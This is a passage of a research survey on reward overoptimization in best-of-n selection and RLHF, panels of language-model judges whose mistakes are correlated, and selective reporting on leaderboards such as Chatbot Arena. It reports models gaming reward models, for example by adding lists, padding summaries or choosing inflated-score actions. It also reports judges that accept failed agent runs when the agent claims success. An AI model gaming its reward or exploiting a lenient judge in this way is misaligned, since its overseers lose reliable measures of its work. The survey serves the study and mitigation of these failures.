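To measure how hard best-of-n pushes, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which describes how far the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n they calculated it as

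KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of KL, the gain in true quality closely followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the damage grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. For example, if 19 candidates gave the best results, the gain would be gone at about 8,000 candidates under this formula. The authors chose the formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

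Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true quality. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap.

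Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always predicts higher true quality. The predicted quality follows the shrinkage formula, so the winner is worse than its score suggests but does not get worse as the search widens. The decline must have another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or a reward model that fails on unusual answers.

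Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that gets the highest possible score. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one contains the trick is 1.6 percent, so selection usually still improves the answer. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63 percent, and with 12,500 at least one almost certainly does. If every reward model gives the trick the highest score, no inner rule will help.

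Best-of-n is very effective at raising a reward model's score. In tests on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest possible score at each KL divergence from the original model, while three common training methods fell well short. Reaching the highest divergence took almost 10,000 candidates per prompt, too many for everyday use. The tests measured only the reward model's score, so if the reward model is flawed, best-of-n would be just as effective at finding responses that exploit its flaws.

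### Two experiments with groups of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao's set-up to test ensembles of five reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In one version, the authors reversed a quarter of these labels because human raters disagree about that often.

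They selected from up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They compared mean scoring, worst-case scoring and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, instead of the standard deviation, from the mean. All three improved final quality over a single model's average, by up to about 30 percent with correct labels and up to about 75 percent with a quarter of the labels wrong.

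When labels were wrong, mean scoring still overoptimized, but worst-case scoring and the variance penalty did not. The authors concluded that these cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model to earn higher scores, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

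Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But on both tasks where the researchers compared the models' choices, two models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

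For summaries of Reddit posts, the authors measured how often the selected answer beat one from the original language model. A larger reward model did the judging. With their largest ensemble members and mean scoring, the results were:

| Reward models used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differ in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% |
| Five that differ in pretraining seed | 90% |

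Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of using five models, because models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so the authors also used a separate language model as a judge. It too rated the ensembles above single models. Worst-case scoring did worse than the alternatives overall, but slightly better than the mean with smaller models on the summarization task.

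Reinforcement learning revealed mistakes that every member of the ensemble made. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers contained lists, with little difference between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists. Training against each of three individual members had the same effect. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which made errors less likely but the summaries less informative.

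### Why the two experiments disagree

Both papers found that combining reward models improves best-of-n selection, but they differ on how much of the problem remains, partly because they define quality differently.

In Coste's experiment, the gold model is right by definition. If it prefers long answers, long answers are better, and a reward model that learns the same preference makes no mistake. The remaining errors come from small models, limited data and false labels, and changing the training seed can reduce some of these. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, so all the reward models could learn the same misleading pattern from the same comparisons. Their result is therefore the better guide for a developer that wants to please people.

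The number of candidates probably matters too. Coste and colleagues considered up to 12,500, and Eisenstein and colleagues at most 64. The larger search is more likely to find a rare answer that one model greatly overrates, and worst-case scoring protects against such answers better than the mean does. They are less common among 64 candidates, which may help explain why the choice of rule made little difference there.

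The papers also differed in their reinforcement learning methods. Coste and colleagues recorded quality at different points during training, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. Eisenstein's group points out that a model measured during training may not yet have reached the highest score available at a given KL. Stopping early could hide some of the overoptimization.

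### Newer tests of ensembles

Later experiments support the more cautious view. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was an average from the model in training and three fixed language models from other developers. The trained model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. Mixing models from several developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the decline in accuracy.

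Afrin and Shihab tested the inner rule directly. They had a small language model write 32 responses to each of 320 grade-school problems, and had five judges score them. They reserved 120 problems for the final test. Each problem has a known answer, so they could check whether the selected response was correct.

| Inner rule | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
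| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

These differences are too small to show that any rule is better than the mean. Two other, more complicated rules did no better. All the rules improved on the language model's ordinary accuracy of about 3 percent. A correct answer was available on about 37 percent of the test problems, but every rule chose a wrong answer on most of those problems.

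Averaging had a clearer effect on overstatement, which was significantly higher with the best single judge. When Afrin and Shihab compared all possible panels, using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points and reduced overstatement. In a separate test, a panel of four was about as accurate as 1.5 independent judges. These results come from one weak language model and one kind of problem, and could differ for stronger models.

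Afrin and Shihab also derived a way to calculate an upper limit on a panel's errors from a limited number of test cases. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

An ensemble of five separately pretrained models is more varied than one model fine-tuned five times, but it takes far more compute to train. Either ensemble must also score every candidate five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less compute. Reward models can share most of their network and differ only in their final layers or in small added components. Developers can also average the parameters of several reward models to make one. However, models that share a network may still make the common mistakes that varied pretraining reduces, and a merged model gives only one score, so developers cannot use it to detect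 disagreement.

### Penalties that do not depend on disagreement

Disagreement between reward models is a poor warning sign for answers unlike anything in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong way on such answers. They may then agree on a high score that their training data does little to support.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how unfamiliar an answer is. They use a single reward model and train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The prediction is less accurate for unusual answers, and the program subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. In one example, the reward model ranked a long but incorrect solution first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

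On the grade-school problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1 percent. The penalty therefore prevented most of the later decline and gave a somewhat higher peak.

On harder problems, the program did better when it ignored the reward model and simply chose the most familiar answer. With 512 candidates, accuracy was:

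| Selection method | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty was useful even outside its training data, which contained only the easier mathematics problems. Its weakness is that it favors typical answers, so it may penalize an original solution more than a common mistake.

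In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) bring worst-case scoring into training without a separate reward model. They divide the preference data into equal parts and fine-tune one copy of a language model on each. When the system answers a prompt, it gives each possible response roughly the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it. A response is therefore likely only if every copy gives it a reasonably high probability.

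To generate an answer exactly this way, one copy proposes a response, and the system is more likely to accept it if the other copies also give it a high probability. If the system rejects the response, it tries again, so answers take longer when the copies disagree. Most experiments used a faster approximation that combines the copies' probabilities one word fragment at a time.

The evaluation compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on a standard set of instructions. With a Llama model, the new method won 76.1 percent of comparisons, while two earlier methods that also aim to prevent overoptimization won 70.7 and 69.7 percent. With a Mistral model, the new method won 87.2 percent, and the earlier methods won 82.8 and 72.4 percent.

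Three copies were enough to prevent a late decline with Llama, and two were enough with Mistral and Zephyr, another model of the same size. Adding more reduced quality on Mistral and Zephyr because each copy learned from less data. According to the paper's theory, the best group is the smallest one that makes the combined estimate reliably cautious, but the proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, a much simpler setting than real language.

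A developer can also relax the outer maximum by using *soft best-of-n*, which chooses a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly selected ones with inflated scores. Soft selection reduced the problem modestly. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of safety constraints under every type of scoring error, so a developer would have to test settings against the errors it expects.

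## Panels of language-model judges: majority, veto and shared mistakes

A general-purpose language model acting as a judge receives a task, an answer and grading instructions, and writes a verdict such as "valid" or "invalid". When several models judge the same answer, a program combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote.

Judges that see the same material can differ widely in strictness. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades answers one assertion at a time, by majority vote among three models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5 percent of the assertions, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7 percent. An any-approval rule would therefore pass at least 63.5 percent, and a unanimity rule at most 41.7 percent. Majority voting limits the influence of the most lenient and strictest judges, which helps if the middle judge is about right.

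### Why a majority of lenient judges is lenient

Often most of the panel errs in the same direction. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Overall, the judges wrongly accepted failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones; for the strongest judges, it was about twice as often. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the agent had claimed success.

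If these judges err independently, a majority vote accepts more bad answers than a single judge does. When each judge accepts 75 percent of bad answers, a majority of three accepts 84 percent of them, and a panel of 14 that requires eight approvals accepts 96 percent. Adding voters improves a majority only when each voter is right more often than wrong, and on bad answers these judges are usually wrong.

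Better instructions can reduce the share of judges' mistakes that are wrong approvals. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to difficult questions against the correct answers. Wrong approvals made up 81.3 percent of the judges' mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4 percent with detailed instructions and examples, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

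### Four objections out of fourteen

Another remedy is to let a minority of the judges reject an answer. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* on feedback for programming students. They had 14 language models comment on the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models and found 86.5 to 95.4 percent of them valid, depending on the model.

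Most judges approved more than 96 percent of the valid comments (their *true positive rate*) but rejected fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones (their *true negative rate*). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but it also approved the fewest valid ones, 83.8 percent. Only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid, so a judge could approve everything and still have an overall accuracy of about 92.5 percent.

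Jain and colleagues used the verdicts to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. For each method, they reported the largest gap between its estimate and the experts' figure across the six models. That gap was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 14.8 for a majority vote, and 2.8 when four objections were enough to reject a comment.

If all 14 judges vote, this veto is equivalent to a quorum of 11, because 11 approvals allow at most three objections. For judges with a true positive rate of 96 percent and a true negative rate of 25 percent, one objection outweighs seven approvals. Under the quorum formula for independent votes, three objections would already make a comment more likely invalid than valid.

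The improvement from 14.8 to 2.8 points comes partly from the veto and partly from repairing the data. About 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges had not followed the required format. Jain and colleagues repaired many of them by matching misquoted comments and standardizing labels, which left 3.5 percent missing. The repair alone cut the majority's error from 14.8 to 4.8 points. The veto's error of 2.8 points also comes from the repaired data, so the fair comparison is with the majority's 4.8.

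The veto and the quorum also handle missing votes differently. Suppose ten judges approve a comment, two object and two return nothing readable. The comment passes under the veto, because two objections are too few to block it, but fails under a quorum of 11 approvals. The veto in effect counts a missing vote as an approval. This worked well here because most comments were valid. It would be dangerous in a safety review, where a system could pass because its judges failed to answer.

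The worst judge erred by being too strict, not too lenient. It estimated that 75.2 percent of one model's comments were valid when the true figure was 92.8 percent. Calling every comment valid would have given a largest error of 13.5 points, smaller than that judge's and smaller than the majority vote's before the repair.

### Why the veto's small error can mislead

The veto rejected only 30.9 percent of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority, so it still let more than two-thirds of them through. Its estimates were close to the truth because it also rejected 4.5 percent of the valid comments, and the two kinds of mistake nearly canceled. That depends on the share of bad output. If the veto's two rates stayed the same, it would give these results:

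| Invalid comments | Valid comments | Share the veto approves | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.5% | −4.5 |
| 7.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 90.2% | +10.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 82.3% | +32.3 |

A developer that used this veto on a much worse model would therefore greatly overrate it. The threshold of four is also specific to the experiment. Jain and colleagues chose it by comparing thresholds against the experts' labels, so the 2.8-point figure is the best of several results and may be somewhat optimistic for new models.

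Under a stricter veto, a single objection would be enough to reject a comment. The panel would then stop roughly three-quarters of the invalid comments, but it would pass only the valid ones that all 14 judges approved, about 58 percent. No judge objected to the remaining quarter of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have caught them without rejecting comments that every judge accepted.

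Shared mistakes explain much of the veto's weakness. If 14 judges had each accepted 96 percent of valid comments and rejected 25 percent of invalid ones, and had erred independently, a veto requiring at least four objections would have caught 48 percent of the invalid comments and rejected only about 0.2 percent of the valid ones.

### Correcting the estimate with labeled examples

Jain and colleagues prefer to measure each judge's leniency and correct for it. If g is the true share of valid comments, a judge should approve

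share approved = g × true positive rate + (1 − g) × (1 − true negative rate)

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 96 percent and a true negative rate of 25 percent approves 92 percent of a new model's comments. Solving for g gives 81 percent, 11 points below the share the judge approved. This estimate is sensitive to the judge's measured rates. If the true negative rate were 20 percent instead of 25, g would be 75 percent.

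Using all 14 judges makes the estimate steadier. The method finds the shares and rates that best explain how often each judge approved each model's comments, while keeping them close to the values the experts' labels imply. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments made it about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models reduced its error to 1.2 points. With five models labeled, only one remained for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of single-model errors, while the veto's 2.8 is its largest error across six models. That easier test may explain part of the apparent advantage.

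The method assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every model, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes. It also estimates only the overall share of valid comments, so a teacher deciding whether to show a student a particular comment still needs a verdict on that comment.

### Nine judges worth about two

Labeled examples also let researchers measure how far judges share their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did this with nine models from seven families (groups of models from the same developer). In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

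For each judge, the study made a list with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. It calculated the correlation between the lists for each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, which gives an effective number of judges of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and at this correlation even an unlimited panel could not exceed about 2.6. Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

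The study then simulated independent judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates, on items of similar difficulty. The next table compares their majority vote with the real panel's.

| Task | Effective judges | Real majority | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Same task, other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
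| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The shortfall ranged from about 7 to 22 percentage points. Even when all the judges gave the same label, as they did on 319 items in the main test, that label was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

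Choosing judges from different developers may do little to reduce shared mistakes. When the study kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, below the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. Errors were only slightly more similar within families than between them, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The best models also tended to fail on the same hard items, so picking the best from each family made the panel more alike.

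*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a newer and somewhat more favorable result. It found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten models with downloadable weights, making them worth 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style and training seed again did not remove the shared errors. Treating the ten votes on each item as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so an analyst could mistake chance differences for real ones.

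### What a panel can and cannot improve

Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested juries made up of repeated answers by the same model on choosing the better of two responses. On a set of deliberately misleading examples, the errors in a model's repeated answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. Juries of different models also fell short of what independent votes would achieve.

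Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results were more encouraging. They had models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were from 1 to 7, and compared each judge's average rating with that of human annotators. Averaging the ratings of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, reduced the typical bias by 37 percent for positivity and 35 percent for toxicity. If the judges' biases had been unrelated and centered on zero, the reduction would have been about 42 percent. Using more than three judges brought little further benefit.

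These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much too high or too low a judge's ratings were on average across about 500 sentences. A model that rates high and one that rates low can cancel each other's bias even if both misjudge the same sentences. The other two studies counted wrong verdicts on individual items, where such cancellation does not help.

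The studies also compare panels with different baselines. In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was barely more accurate than the best judge but 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge, which was right 67.5 percent of the time. A developer that doesn't know which judge is best therefore gains from using several. One that has enough labeled items to find the best judge may do better with that judge alone, although part of that judge's measured lead will be luck because it was picked as the top scorer of nine.

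More sophisticated ways of combining votes have given mixed results. In the study of nine judges, neither estimating each judge's error rates from the votes nor giving accurate judges more weight closed more than 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which took correlations into account, closed 21 percent of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority on another.

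Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had more success in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Their method learns which judges tend to vote together, and allows the pattern to differ between positive and negative items. Two judges that nearly always approve together count for little more than one. If judges approve in unison more often when an item is bad, the method can count unanimous approval as evidence against the item. With six judges, replacing a simple majority vote with this method raised accuracy from 80 to 90 percent at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 69 to 79 percent at detecting toxic comments, and from 60 to 68 percent at checking summaries.

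Simply counting votes evidently discards useful information on some tasks. But learning the patterns in the judges' votes requires votes on many items, and those patterns may change when the developer replaces a judge or starts testing a different kind of model.

### A leaderboard scored by a jury

Shared errors matter more when somebody selects the highest score. Arbuzov calculates what happens when a jury of language models scores 20 equally good AI models and a leaderboard ranks them by average score. Besides fresh noise, each judge has a lasting bias that differs from one AI model to the next, perhaps because it favors certain styles. With N models and k judges, the winner's average overstatement is

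m(N) × √(b² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) + s²/k)

Here m(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal errors (1.87 for 20 models), b is the typical size of a judge's bias, s is the size of the noise, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' biases. The overstatement never falls below m(N) × b × √ρ, however many judges vote.

Arbuzov sets b to 0.5 and s to 1, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The last column shows what the results mean for models that all have a true success rate of 50%.

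| Jury | Winner's overstatement (log-odds) | Winner's apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.09 | 89% |
| Ten judges, independent biases | 0.66 | 66% |
| Ten judges, correlation 0.9 | 1.07 | 74% |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.9 | 0.89 | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.9, going from ten judges to a hundred lowers the overstatement of the winner only from 1.07 to 0.91. Replacing some of the ten with less similar judges would help more. If that reduced the correlation to 0.4, ten judges would overstate the winner by 0.87, which is less than any number of judges would at a correlation of 0.9.

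Adding variety can also make a jury worse if the new judges are more biased. If their biases were twice as large, the limit would be 1.02 even at a correlation of 0.3. An organization choosing a jury therefore needs to know how biased the candidates are as well as how much they differ. These figures come from assumed values of b, s and ρ, and the overstatement is smaller when the models really differ in quality.

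### How to measure the mistakes that judges share

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal the error that judges share. If two judges give a system 78 and 80, each may be wrong by one point, or both may overrate it by almost 20. Comparing two separate panels doesn't help if they share the bias, because the bias makes them agree more.

Testing judges on items with known answers separates the possibilities. In the method Arbuzov describes for judges that give scores, each judge scores the same item several times. The variation between those scores is the judge's noise, and the gap between its average score and the known answer is its lasting bias on that item. Comparing these gaps across judges, item by item, shows how much of the bias they share.

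When verdicts are yes-or-no, an organization can measure how much judges' mistakes overlap by counting. Suppose two judges each examine the same 100 bad answers, and each wrongly approves 30. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve about 9 of the same answers. If they both approve 24, their errors have a correlation of 0.71, and five judges that similar would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. The organization should repeat the count for good answers, where the correlation may differ.

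The test set need not be enormous. In the study of nine judges, the effective number of judges stabilized after 200 to 300 items. But if only 7.5 percent of outputs are bad, 300 random ones would contain about 22 bad ones, too few to identify which failures all the judges miss. An organization could add more bad examples, including planted mistakes, as long as they resemble the mistakes it expects in practice.

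Measuring the mistakes that a panel's judges share requires correct answers from outside the panel. In their test of answer checking, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90 percent of their 60 judge set-ups agreed on it, as happened for 553 of the 600 items. The judges' average accuracy of 96.5 percent therefore leaves out any mistake that nearly all of them made.

In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges got 51 items wrong, judged by the human labels. Of these, 36 were in the third of the items on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity does not explain all the shared mistakes, because on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones.

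Arbuzov proposes a test of whether such measurements are useful. An organization would use them to predict how replacing one judge will change the amount by which a leaderboard overstates its winner, then replace the judge and check the prediction.

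## Testing many variants and reporting the best score

A leaderboard can overstate how good its top model is even when every score is public, and the problem gets worse when developers choose which scores to publish. Suppose a developer submits ten variants of a model to an unbiased test and publishes only the best result. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine will mistake the highest of ten scores for a single measurement.

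The winning variant may score above the average for two reasons: it may be better, or it may have been lucky. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s and the test's error has a standard deviation of e, then on average

real gain = m(N) × s² / √(s² + e²)

overstatement = m(N) × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here m(N) is again the average maximum of N standard normal errors.

### The 27 variants before Llama 4

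Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and has them vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The scores measure which answers people prefer, so they are weak evidence of safety.

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al.) reported that some developers had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they liked best. The researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates because models can misstate their origin.

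The Llama 4 Maverick model that Meta did list on LMArena ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta released a different version to the public, and users noticed that it lacked the listed model's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customized to suit human preferences. Collecting more votes on a customized model doesn't make its score apply to the version that customers get.

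Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing. They drew variants' true scores from a normal distribution centered on 1200 and recorded the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in the main text, but about 50 points for twenty in an appendix. The first gain implies that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

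They then ran two small experiments on the real leaderboard, using models from Cohere, where many of them worked. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that ran the site, objected to both the simulation and the experiments. It argued that the simulated gain depends entirely on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. The company estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this effect to shrink toward zero as new users voted. It argued that any larger gain would have to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of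 a benchmark's job.

LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It put one copy at 1069 ± 27 and the other at 1054, with a margin of 18 to 22 points. The 1054 differs slightly from the paper's figure.

On fairness, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was available.

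The two sides also disagreed about data. Developers who test models privately receive users' prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. LMArena replied that this result does not show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge. It also said the paper had understated the share of open models on the leaderboard, which the company put at 40.9 percent.

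### What each side established

The two sides nearly agree on how much noise inflates the best score. By Singh and colleagues' formula, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. They calculate that the best score among 50 identical variants would be overstated by 17.7 points, but they use the √(2 log n) limit instead of the exact average. The exact average gives 14 points, close to LMArena's 11.

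They disagree mainly about whether to count real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, rightly objects that the simulation conflates these differences with voting noise. The simulation as described contains no voting noise, so its entire gain comes from finding a better variant. The next table separates the effects of real differences and voting noise for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

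| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ in quality, the more a developer gains from private testing and the less the winner's score overstates its quality. A developer that can test 27 variants could therefore have a large advantage over one that tests a single model, even if every published score is nearly correct. The size of Meta's advantage depends on how much its variants differed, but Singh and colleagues did not have the variants' scores, and LMArena's reply does not include them.

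The overlapping intervals do not refute the experiment with identical copies. If they are 95 percent intervals, the 17-point gap is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. A developer who publishes the higher score exploits that chance. With two copies measured this imprecisely, always publishing the higher score would overstate the model's score by about 7 points on average. One pair of copies is too few to measure this effect, so the experiment only illustrates it.

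The 38-point gap between the two larger versions probably reflects some real difference, since it would be a little over two standard errors if those scores were similarly uncertain.

LMArena's strongest point is that selecting a better model is useful, which is true for users who want what Arena's voters want. A developer that picks the variant with the longest or most flattering answers also makes a real gain on Arena, but that gain may not help a customer who wants accurate answers.

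### What Arena changed

LMArena's first remedy, in an earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy*, was to label a model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. The label applied only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025 the company introduced a broader rule, recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Any model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes.

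The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps this label but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. Developers that list a model early must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private selection. Developers can test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every variant's score and a limit of, for example, three private variants at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

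It also lets Arena list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, although most get more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best score among 27 identical variants would be 22 points too high.

Fresh votes reduce the overstatement, but how fast depends on whether the old votes still count, which the policy does not specify. If they do, and the score behaves like a simple average, a 13-point overstatement from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 3 after 10,000. If only fresh votes count, the overstatement disappears at once, although the score is less precise at first.

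### Fresh re-scoring, step by step

A developer can apply the second method to any test. Suppose five variants of a model all have a true safety score of 70, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 4 points.

1. The developer tests all five. They score 76, 73, 70, 68 and 64, and it chooses the first.
2. It decides how many new questions to use and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is.
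3. It obtains questions that played no part in training the variants or choosing among them.
4. It tests only the chosen variant, which scores 71.
5. It publishes the 71 with its margin of error, and states that it chose from five variants.

The new score of 71 could as easily have been 69, but over many such cases the new score would average 70, while the best first-round score would average about 75. The developer should not average the 76 with the 71, because the result would still include half of the first score's luck.

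The second step is essential. Suppose the developer needs a score of 75 and may discard a disappointing re-score. The chosen variant has an 11 percent chance of reaching 75. If it fails, the developer can re-score the next variant, and so on. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 43 percent, and the passing score averages 77, which is further from the truth than the best first-round score would have been. Although every re-score used fresh questions, the developer has again taken the maximum.

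Fresh questions also cannot correct a test that makes the same error every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the practice of choosing a policy with one predictive model and estimating its benefit with another, trained on separate data. If both models make the same systematic mistake, a policy that looks good only because of that mistake will look good under both. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, where no assignment could improve employment, evaluation with predictive models still reported gains of about 60 percent. Likewise, a judge that overrates confident answers will overrate them on new questions too.

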